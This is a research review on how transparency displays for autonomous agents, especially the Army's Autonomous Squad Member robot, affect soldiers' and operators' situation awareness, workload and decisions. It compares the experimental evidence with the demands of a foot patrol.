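Participants in all three ASM experiments watched a simulated squad. A soldier on patrol would be part of the squad and would read the same icons while walking, looking for the enemy and carrying a weapon. The table compares the experiments with the patrol that Boyce and colleagues imagined.

| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment | Patrol |
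|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45 college students | 60 people, university students | Number and background not stated | Trained soldiers |
| Posture | Almost certainly seated | Probably seated | Probably seated | Walking, crouching or crawling |
| Display position | Computer in front of the participant | Probably a computer screen | Probably a computer screen | Small screen on the body armor |
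| Other tasks | None | Watching a video feed for threats | Looking for targets | Watching for the enemy, keeping up with the squad, listening to the radio |
| Time limits | None described | None described | None described | Set by events |
| Cost of a mistake | None described | None described | None described | Injury, death or lost supplies |

The first experiment is the best documented. Boyce and colleagues had each student use a computer in a laboratory room and paid them $15 an hour regardless of their answers. For the other two experiments, the participants' posture and screen position are inferred from the tasks. Neither the abstracts by Selkowitz and colleagues nor the U.S. Army announcement of the third experiment mentions a deadline or a penalty for mistakes.

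The use of students may also matter. Only one of the 45 in the first experiment described himself as a novice computer user. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, found that the more often soldiers used computers, the less workload they reported with each of four robot displays (correlations of −0.40 to −0.51). If the same is true of the ASM display, students may have found it easier than many soldiers would. But Barber and colleagues also based the pace of a threat-detection task on earlier research with undergraduates, and their soldiers found even the fastest version undemanding. Student results could therefore underestimate or overestimate the workload for soldiers.

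### Reading a screen while walking

In *Scaling Robotic Displays*, Redden, Pettitt and colleagues (2010) measured how walking affects the use of a robot's display. At Fort Benning, Georgia, 36 soldiers steered a PackBot, a small reconnaissance robot, along a course of about 200 meters. Tents, hills and a tunnel hid the robot from view, so the soldiers had to steer using its camera. On half of the runs they stood still while driving and then walked up to the robot, and on the other half they walked while driving.

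Each soldier used two displays with each method, a 6.5-inch handheld screen and a much smaller screen in front of one eye. The researchers call the second a helmet-mounted display, although it was attached to goggles. The table gives the average results after they excluded one soldier with extreme scores.

| Measure | Handheld, standing | Handheld, walking | Helmet, standing | Helmet, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
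| Time to finish (seconds) | 218 | 240 | 254 | 288 |
| Driving errors | 1.89 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Times off course | 2.14 | 3.31 | 4.66 | 5.34 |
| Objects found | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 39.1 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 49.9 |

Averaged over the two displays, soldiers who drove while walking made about 32 percent more driving errors and found about 23 percent fewer objects. They also left the course more often. All three differences were only just significant, with p-values between 0.039 and 0.046.

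Performance was measurably worse, but workload rose by 3.3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.085). The second ASM experiment could easily have missed an increase of that size. In Barber and colleagues' threat-detection task, soldiers detected 97 percent of threats at a moderate pace and 88 percent at a fast one, but their workload ratings also did not differ significantly. A workload questionnaire that shows no difference between two ASM displays is therefore weak evidence that soldiers would perform equally well with both.

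The researchers placed simulated bombs and target silhouettes on the course where soldiers could see them only through the robot's camera. The drop in objects found therefore shows that walking made people worse at using the screen. The experiment's only evidence on whether the screen made them worse at seeing what was around them is the soldiers' ratings of their own ability to maintain situation awareness. They rated it 4.89 out of 7 when standing with the handheld screen and 4.58 when walking with it. With the helmet display, the ratings were 4.44 when standing and 3.58 when walking.

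Many soldiers dealt with the conflict by stopping. On the walking runs they stopped about five times with either display, for an average of about six seconds with the handheld screen and eight with the helmet display. Redden and colleagues note that many soldiers had unwittingly gone back to driving while standing still. A soldier in a moving squad could not stop so freely, because each stop would hold up the people behind him or open a gap in front.

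The researchers conclude that most soldiers won't be able to steer a robot while walking until robots can navigate more independently. The ASM was meant to steer itself, so its display should require far less of a soldier's attention than the PackBot's did. But the researchers note that autonomy reduces workload only to the extent that the robot is reliable. A soldier who has seen the ASM mistake crawling for an attack has good reason to check its screen more often.

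### Watching for threats with a robot's video feed

*Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017) reports a field study that tested how a robot's information affects a person's attention to the surroundings. Twenty-two men each walked two kilometers through a military training site built to resemble a town, where they encountered civilians, suspects and improvised explosive devices. All of them had a route map on a handheld display that they viewed with one eye. Part of the study compared men who had only the map with men who also received images from an unmanned vehicle 20 to 50 meters ahead.

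The group with the images was slower to respond to threats and slower to orient, that is, to work out what an observation implies before deciding what to do. Its members reported more workload, more frustration and more difficulty dividing their attention between the display and the environment. The abstract doesn't give the size of the differences, and with 22 people in two groups the estimates must be rough.

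Of the studies with people on foot, this one gives the most direct evidence that information from a robot can delay a response to danger. Both groups carried a display, so the difference came from the added images and not from having a screen. The researchers attribute part of the effect to the novelty of the technology and to how they had implemented it, so training might reduce it. Video is also harder to use than icons because a person has to search a moving picture for something important, whereas the ASM's software would already have reduced the scene to a plan, a motivator and a predicted outcome.

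More video helped in another experiment. In *Is more information better?* (Ophir-Arbelle, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2013), 30 former infantry soldiers who had never operated unmanned vehicles had to identify things in an urban area and orient themselves in it, in two scenarios. They used either video from an aircraft alone or that video plus a feed from a ground vehicle.

In the first scenario, people with both feeds did better at both tasks. In the second, they did better at identification and no worse at orientation. They also made fewer false reports and found the work less mentally demanding. Eye tracking showed that they used both feeds, so the improvement did not come simply from ignoring the aerial view and watching the ground.

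The two studies are compatible if the value of extra information depends on what else a person has to watch. In the experiment by Ophir-Arbelle and colleagues, the participants' main job was to get information from the video, and the ground view showed details that are hard to see from the air. On the two-kilometer walk, participants had to divide their attention between the video and the street. This explanation is an inference, since the studies also differed in their participants, displays and kinds of video. A direct test would give the same people the same feeds at a desk and on patrol.

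The contrast matters for the ASM because participants' main task in its second experiment was monitoring the robot. Someone whose main task is watching the street might benefit less from the robot's projections than they did, and might find them more of a burden.

### Screen size and position

In *Robotic Displays for Dismounted Warfighters*, Oron-Gilad, Redden and Minkov (2011) had 31 soldiers at Fort Benning use three display devices to drive a ground robot and to gather intelligence from an unmanned vehicle. They conclude that soldiers on foot can do both with a handheld device whose video window measures only 4.3 inches. The type of display affected performance when soldiers needed both a video feed and a digital map, but did not significantly affect driving.

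An earlier experiment in the same line of research as *Scaling Robotic Displays* found that a 3.5-inch screen was enough for driving a small, slow robot, although the soldiers sat under a tent. The ASM's transparency module has only a few icons, so it would probably fit on a screen that size. But these results concern whether soldiers could do a task with a small screen, not how quickly they could read it, and a soldier who can make out every icon might still take too long to do so.

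Results for helmet-mounted displays are somewhat mixed. Redden and colleagues found that soldiers drove more slowly and made more errors with a helmet-mounted display than with a handheld screen, whereas Oron-Gilad and colleagues found no significant difference in driving between displays. Both teams warn against putting a robot's display in front of one eye without careful testing.

The soldiers' complaints help explain why. Redden and colleagues recorded 23 complaints of eyestrain with the helmet display and four with the handheld screen. Many soldiers had to close one eye because each eye received a different image, and those who wore glasses had to take them off. The display also blocked part of the soldiers' view while they walked. However, soldiers complained of glare only three times with the helmet display, compared with 12 times with the handheld screen.

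Transparent glasses could avoid blocking a soldier's view, but the display would still compete with his surroundings for attention. In their review of earlier research, Redden and colleagues report that people wearing head-mounted displays can become absorbed in the display and may be less likely to notice unexpected events.

These studies did less testing of screens worn elsewhere on the body. Redden and colleagues cite a 2007 Army experiment by Scribner and colleagues in which stationary soldiers shot better and fired their first shot sooner with a small forearm display than with a helmet display. This supports the forearm over the helmet for a soldier in a defensive position, but it doesn't show which is better when the soldier is walking. Redden and colleagues also didn't test a screen on the body armor, where Boyce and colleagues imagined the ASM display. A chest-mounted screen would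 leave both hands free, but the soldier would still have to look down to read it.

Vibration from a vest or belt would also leave a soldier's eyes free. It is well suited to an alert or a direction, but the soldier would have trouble learning enough patterns for it to convey the robot's plan, reason and forecast.

### How often and in what form soldiers ask for reports

Barber and colleagues let soldiers decide when to look at a robot's information. Their 29 participants, also from the Officer Candidate School at Fort Benning, sat at computers and watched a simulated street from the viewpoint of a soldier walking along it. They clicked on enemy soldiers and armed civilians. Meanwhile, an unseen robot traveled through another part of the town. Participants could request a report on its surroundings, as text or as an image, but the street simulation kept running while they looked at the report.

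The soldiers requested a report every 12.4 seconds on average. This figure shouldn't be used to set the refresh rate of a real display, because the task encouraged frequent requests. Soldiers had to judge whether the robot's route was safe, and three unsafe reports in a row meant it was not. The robot could produce a new report every ten seconds, so applying the rule properly required requesting nearly every report.

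The change under pressure is more informative. The researchers varied how many people appeared on the street per minute.

| People appearing per minute | Reports requested per stretch of route | Correct responses in threat detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.7 | 91% |
| 30 | 12.9 | 97% |
| 60 | 9.2 | 88% |

Soldiers requested about 29 percent fewer reports at the fastest pace than at the moderate one, evidently because they gave the street priority when it became busy. This is sensible, but it means a soldier is likely to look at the robot's display least when events are changing fastest, which may also be when the robot changes its plan. Barber and colleagues suggest that a robot should report more or less often depending on the soldier's task, instead of following a fixed schedule.

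Seventeen soldiers requested more text reports than images and 12 requested more images than text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most usually chose their preferred format, but 25 of the 29 used both at some point. Those who liked text said it gave them the number of threats directly, whereas they had to count the threats in an image. Others found the text hard to scan because the lines for ordinary and critical threats looked alike. The number of words or pictures therefore matters less than how much work the reader still has to do. The red squares on the ASM display save the soldier some of this work by showing the size of a predicted loss, provided that the soldier remembers what they mean.

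In another part of the study, the robot asked the soldier for help choosing a route. One version of the request used short arrows to show only the possible directions. The other used longer arrows to trace each route, including any obstacles and where the robot would end up.

| Result | Short arrows | Long arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 55% | 72% |
| Time to answer | 4.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
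| Workload (out of 100) | 13.3 | 16.4 |

The long arrows resemble a SAT Level 3 display because they show the consequences of a plan. They led to significantly better choices and significantly higher workload. The 0.9-second difference in answering time was not significant, but an experiment with 29 people could miss a real difference of that size when individual times vary by two seconds or more. Unlike the status reports, these requests paused the simulation, so the soldiers could not miss a threat while they answered. Four soldiers still complained about having to turn away from their main task to make decisions for the robot.

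### How a longer glance can hide a threat

To use an icon, a soldier has to look down, find it, interpret it and then look back at his surroundings. The time this takes can matter even if it never feels like hard work. Suppose he looks at the screen for *g* seconds at regular intervals of *T* seconds, and a threat is visible for *d* seconds. He misses the threat completely if it appears after he looks down and disappears before he looks up. If *g* is longer than *d*, the probability is:

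P(miss) = (*g* − *d*) / *T*

If the soldier's glance lasts no longer than the threat is visible, he sees at least part of the threat's appearance. The table uses an interval of 12 seconds, close to the average in Barber and colleagues' experiment. The time in the last row is about how long their soldiers took to read and answer a request with long arrows, so it represents a decision rather than a quick check.

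| Length of each look | Chance of missing a threat visible for 0.5 seconds | Chance of missing a threat visible for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 1 second | 4% | 0% |
| 1.5 seconds | 8% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 38% | 25% |

When a glance already takes a second, an extra half-second doubles the risk of missing the briefest threats but makes no difference for threats that stay visible longer. For the same total viewing time, several short looks are safer than one long look. This is the best argument for an "at a glance" module, provided soldiers can read it in short glances.

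The calculation leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Soldiers don't look at a screen on a fixed schedule, and Barber and colleagues' results suggest that they look less often when busy. But a soldier who looks up also needs a moment to refocus and find his place in the scene, which makes the effective glance longer.

A seated participant may not notice an extra half-second, because the delay has no consequences while the simulation is paused or its targets stay in view. Small delays spread over many glances may also barely change a NASA-TLX score.

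Researchers have measured several parts of this mechanism separately. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an ASM experiment in which fixations lasted longer as the display added information. Redden and colleagues found that walking made soldiers worse at working through a screen, and *Close Target Reconnaissance* reports that people who received a robot's images on foot responded more slowly to threats. The rest is inferred, because none of these studies tested people who walked with the ASM display and responded to real or simulated threats. They therefore can't show how many seconds its motivator or projection icons would take, or whether a soldier would miss anything in that time.

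## Later experiments and reviews of transparency displays

In the second ASM experiment, people understood the robot better when its display included projections. Fuller displays did not improve understanding in the first and third experiments. Other researchers have tested similar displays with nuclear plant operators, ship navigators, Army aviators and students managing unmanned vehicles. Transparency has helped most often when people had to accept, reject or correct what an agent was doing. The evidence is weaker for people who only watch an agent, as ASM participants did, or who are busy with several tasks, as a soldier would be.

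### Seventeen experiments sorted by task

For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases and found 1,575 different articles, of which 17 met their criteria. They excluded technical reports, so the Army's full report on the first ASM experiment could not qualify. Nine of the 17 measured SA.

| Agent | Papers | Effect of more transparency on SA |
|---|---|---|
| ASM, most likely the second experiment | 1 | Better comprehension and projection |
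| ASM, most likely the third experiment | 1 | None |
| ASM, probably a conference paper on the first experiment | 1 | None |
| Several unmanned aircraft | 2 | Better |
| Unmanned aircraft working with a crewed helicopter | 1 | Better on factual questions, no difference in self-ratings |
| Nuclear plant automation | 1 | Better in one of three experiments |
| Simple robot that people supervised | 1 | None |
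| Self-driving vehicle | 1 | None |

Five of the nine papers report an improvement on at least one measure. Without the ASM papers, four of six do. The mixed ASM results are therefore fairly typical, although the count gives small experiments as much weight as large ones, and the 17 experiments had between 10 and 176 participants.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured SA. In the helicopter experiment, transparency improved people's answers to factual questions but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. The nuclear plant researchers used the same kind of rating in two of their three experiments, so they could have missed an improvement in what operators knew.

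Two of the 17 papers report higher workload. One is the ASM paper that found longer eye fixations. In the other, participants rated the task as more physically demanding, which the researchers attributed to the extra text participants had to read. The remaining papers that report workload results found no change or a reduction.

The results for performance depend on what people had to do:

- In six papers, people responded to an agent's proposals. Three of these report that people judged the proposals more accurately with more transparency, and none reports that they judged them less accurately. Response times rose in some experiments and fell in others.
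- In five, people supervised an agent and could step in. They mostly performed better and reported less workload.
- In six, including the three ASM papers, people only monitored the agent. Just one of these papers measured SA, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. It concerned people who looked for targets while monitoring the ASM, so it is almost certainly the third experiment.

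The review's favorable conclusion covers only proposals and supervision. A soldier on patrol would have to decide whether to follow the robot, stop it or ignore it, as well as monitor it. The ASM experiments gave participants nothing to decide, so they may have understated the display's value. But in most experiments on proposals, judging the agent's plan was a large part of the job, whereas a soldier could give it only a moment.

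In one exception among the supervision experiments, nuclear operators who monitored plant-wide automation on dedicated extra displays detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the process, and they recommend integrating information about the agent into the displays people already use. This is relevant to soldiers because their main source of information is the ground in front of them, so a screen on their body armor is always a separate display.

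### Pooled results

Van de Merwe and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the papers reported their statistics too unevenly. Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, calculated one in 2023. She combined ten studies in one of her meta-analyses and could not conclude from them that transparency improves task performance on average.

Transparency can have an effect even when its average effect across experiments is uncertain. Suppose it raises scores by 10 points in five experiments and lowers them by 4 in another five, because the effect depends on the task. The average is a gain of 3 points, but a conventional 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 8, which includes zero.

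Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which combined their group's experiments on a single task, choosing between two unmanned vehicles. Overall, more transparency made people's use of automated advice more accurate, sped up their decisions, lowered their workload and raised their trust. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) each report the same benefits in one experiment. These findings support transparency for people whose main job is checking recommendations, but they are less informative about people who have to look up from the screen.

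Tatasciore and colleagues mention two limits that matter more for a soldier. Earlier experiments suggest that transparency does not offset the harm from time pressure or simultaneous tasks. Transparency can also make people more likely to agree with the machine, including when it is wrong.

A display can improve a person's overall accuracy even as it leads them to accept more of an agent's wrong recommendations. Suppose an agent gives 80 correct and 20 incorrect recommendations. With a simple display, a person accepts 85 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the incorrect ones, and makes the right choice 82 times. With a fuller display, those rates rise to 95 and 50 percent, and the person makes the right choice 86 times but catches only 10 of the agent's mistakes instead of 14. On patrol, the fuller display would be the worse choice if following a wrong recommendation could lead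 the squad into an ambush.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, note that earlier studies usually combined extra information with a recommendation, a combination that may encourage this bias. They argue that it may sometimes be better to give people the information and let them decide unaided. The ASM display is closer to a recommendation, since it shows a plan the robot has already chosen.

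Research has since expanded well beyond transparency displays. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments and other empirical studies of people working with AI, but describe the evidence as dispersed across different fields and concepts.

### Reasons cost time and attention

Two experiments with professionals suggest when a fuller display becomes a burden. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret the output of a system that steers a vessel away from collisions and shallow water. They used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency that differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

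More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans. Heavy traffic generally worsened situation awareness, workload and comprehension time, but navigators still understood the system's reasoning well when the display was more transparent.

The displayed reasons therefore took time to read but were useful in complicated situations. A navigator with several minutes before two ships meet has time to read them, but a soldier under fire may have two seconds to deal with an equally complicated situation. The researchers advise caution about using such displays when time is critical.

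Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found a much less favorable result. Twenty-four qualified Army aviators each completed four sessions of a computer test that required them to do several tasks at once. Software estimated their workload and could take over part of the work. The display showed the automation's state and its reasons in only half of the sessions. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose to hand over a task or the software took it from them.

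The transparent display increased workload (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35) and made the aviators less efficient at handling several tasks. They understood and predicted the situation better with the opaque display (p = 0.005, η² = 0.29). Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098), which depended mainly on whether the handover was voluntary.

The workload effect is large. Each of the 24 aviators used both displays, and an η² of 0.35 corresponds to an average difference between their two workload scores of about 0.7 standard deviations of those differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, roughly three out of four aviators would have had higher workload with the transparent display.

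This experiment is the clearest evidence against assuming that the ASM results would hold for a busy soldier. The aviators were military professionals with several tasks, and the extra information seems to have competed with those tasks for their attention. The comparison isn't exact, because the software took over the aviators' own work, whereas the ASM would have its own job of carrying supplies. The aviators also sat at a computer, so the experiment reproduced the divided attention of a patrol but not its movement or danger. Vogl and colleagues recommend an opaque display by default, with more detail on request or in particular phases of a mission.

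### RoboLeader and the value of one more fact

In the RoboLeader convoy studies, the extra information fit in one line of text, and participants had several other tasks. In the first experiment, giving them a reason for a suggested route change helped without increasing their workload, but adding the age of the report behind it removed the benefit.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also shows that people reported more trust when they were given either no reason or the fullest message. They performed worse and were more complacent in these two conditions, so a designer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have chosen one of the two worse displays.

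The age of a report should help, but only if the reader knows how quickly the information goes out of date. If half of the remaining fog banks clear every 30 minutes, an hour-old report of fog leaves a 25 percent chance that the road is still foggy. If half clear every three hours, the chance is 79 percent. The message "dense fog, 1 hour" supports opposite decisions in the two cases, and a busy participant had to guess which applied. A message such as "fog, probably cleared" would take no more space and leave the reader less to work out.

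In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The effect of RoboLeader's reasons now appeared to depend on how prone participants were to complacency, as measured by a questionnaire. Without reasons, high and low scorers did not differ in complacent behavior. With reasons, people less prone to complacency did better than the others. The reasons seemed to harm the complacency-prone group more than they helped anyone. People who could already compare the routes had less need for an explanation, and some may have accepted it instead of checking.

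Bhaskara's 2017 review, which drew partly on this work, concluded that some transparency improves performance but too much can reduce it. Information about an agent's reasoning generally helped, and the cases where more information hurt performance came from papers led by Wright. But in the RoboLeader results, one added fact was enough to remove the benefit, so the problem was probably its ambiguity rather than the total amount of information. The same may be true of the faint squares on the ASM display, which add little to the screen but leave the reader to decide what to do about a possible loss.

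### Extra information on request

If people differ in how much information they can use, a display could let them choose how much to see. Cha and colleagues suggested this for the ASM's underlying logic, and Vogl and colleagues recommended it for aviators. Tatasciore and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments.

The first experiment had 73 students, who each chose between two unmanned vehicles in 150 missions. An automated adviser was right 80 percent of the time. In 50 missions the students saw little about the adviser's reasoning, in 50 they saw a full explanation, and in 50 they could choose whether to see it. The researchers expected that people who asked for the explanation would read it more carefully.

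Across the two experiments, students asked for the fuller explanation in 41 percent of the missions where they had a choice. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Students did not use the advice more accurately when they had the choice or when the researchers imposed the full explanation, although imposing it made their decisions faster. The first experiment was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect on accuracy as big as the group had usually found, so it is unlikely to have missed an effect of that size.

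The researchers also made sure that asking for more information added no delay or clutter for the students, because people in a pilot study had been reluctant to ask. A soldier would have to find a button and perhaps take a hand off his weapon. He might also fail to ask when the risk is high, since the students' requests varied with difficulty but not with risk.

Explaining the robot before the mission is another way to keep the screen simple. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people and automation performed substantially better together when the instructions explained simple features of the algorithm, but showing the automation's confidence on each trial did not help. For example, if soldiers learned in training that the ASM tends to mistake crawling for taking cover, the display would not have to explain this during a patrol.

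### Robots that people can answer

In 2018, the Army researchers proposed the Dynamic SAT model, a two-way version of the SAT model in which a person and an agent keep revising their goals, reasons and predictions in response to each other. The team planned to add controls for changing the ASM's priorities and test them in a later experiment. The IMPACT interface built for trained military personnel already let operators revise the constraints behind a plan.

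In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, researchers in the Netherlands, had 72 people work with a virtual robot to rescue eight victims within ten minutes. Participants used buttons to report what they had found and where they were going, and the robot adjusted its search accordingly.

Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot. The silent version communicated only when it needed help. The transparent version reported what it was doing and what it had found, and the explainable version also gave its reasons. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and dropped two routine kinds of message when less than five minutes remained.

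Every participant did the task twice. With low interdependence, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and could work almost separately. With high interdependence, they had to rescue all eight in a shared order, and the robot needed help with some of them. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Robot | SA, low interdependence | SA, high interdependence | Workload, low interdependence | Workload, high interdependence |
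|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18 | 56 | 39 | 45 |
| Transparent | 42 | 59 | 35 | 39 |
| Adaptive | 44 | 69 | 34 | 37 |
| Explainable | 47 | 71 | 30 | 37 |

When the partners could work separately, situation awareness was much higher with any of the three communicating robots than with the silent one. When they depended on each other, only the explainable robot produced significantly higher situation awareness than the silent one. People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one, but adding explanations did not raise trust further. The robot's style had no significant effect on workload or team performance.

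The explainable robot's SA advantage is hard to interpret because, as in the first ASM experiment, some displays gave away answers that others did not. In the version with high interdependence, two of the eight SA probes were about which victims the robot could not carry and which it could not identify. The explanations stated both limits, while the transparent robot only asked for help. If people answered those two probes correctly 90 percent of the time instead of 40, the average score would rise by 12.5 points, slightly more than the gap between the explainable and transparent robots.

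The change in probes also makes it hard to tell how much interdependence itself improved SA. Three of the eight questions differed between the two versions of the task, and the answers to those about the robot's limits stayed the same throughout.

The adaptive robot is the most interesting design for users who are short of time. Its users scored almost as high on SA as those who got an explanation every time. They also left more of the victims they found for the robot to collect than users of the silent or transparent robots did, which can save effort if the robot is reliable. With only 18 people per robot, the experiment can't establish that explaining once is as good as explaining repeatedly. But explaining once is a plausible rule for the ASM, which could show why it avoids a type of ground the first time and show only the detour after that.

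All participants could send messages to the robot, so the experiment did not compare two-way with one-way communication. Teams performed better when the person sent more messages, particularly when the partners depended on each other. This may be because the robot used the information, or because people who found victims quickly had more to report. A test of the planned ASM controls would need to give them to only some participants and measure how long those participants looked away from their surroundings to use them.

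Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with an agent. This is relevant to the ASM experiments because participants only watched, whereas a soldier on patrol would see what happens when he follows the robot.

### The claim of consistent improvement

ASM researchers Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) made a stronger claim for transparency than most later work supports. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, they summarized experiments from the ASM project and IMPACT and wrote that the results consistently showed operators' task performance improving as agents became more transparent. The table compares this claim with the published results, including the third ASM experiment, which came later.

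| Experiment | Result that bears on performance |
|---|---|
| ASM, first | Answers to the SA probes did not improve overall |
| ASM, second | Two kinds of SA improved with projections, but not with the motivator alone, and showing uncertainty added nothing |
| ASM, third | No difference in target detection or SA |
| IMPACT, first | Best decisions with the most transparent display |
| IMPACT, second | Best decisions with the most transparent display, but slower responses |

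The claim fits IMPACT, where people accepted or rejected an agent's plans and researchers could count how many of those decisions were correct, but it does not fit the ASM project. Participants in the second ASM experiment had no decision to make about the robot, and the 2018 review reports SA, trust and workload but no results for the threat watch. Van de Merwe and colleagues record performance for only one of the ASM papers, which found no improvement.

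The researchers may have been counting answers to situation awareness (SA) probes as task performance. Their 2018 review does so once. Showing uncertainty did not improve SA further, and the review describes this as no further benefit to people's "performance". Even counted that way, performance improved in only one of the two ASM experiments available in 2017, and only when the display included projections.

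The 2018 review also goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that the ASM work showed the SAT model's effectiveness in predicting performance in a "time constrained mission". The patrol in the scenario was short of time, but the published descriptions of the experiments include no deadline for the participants.
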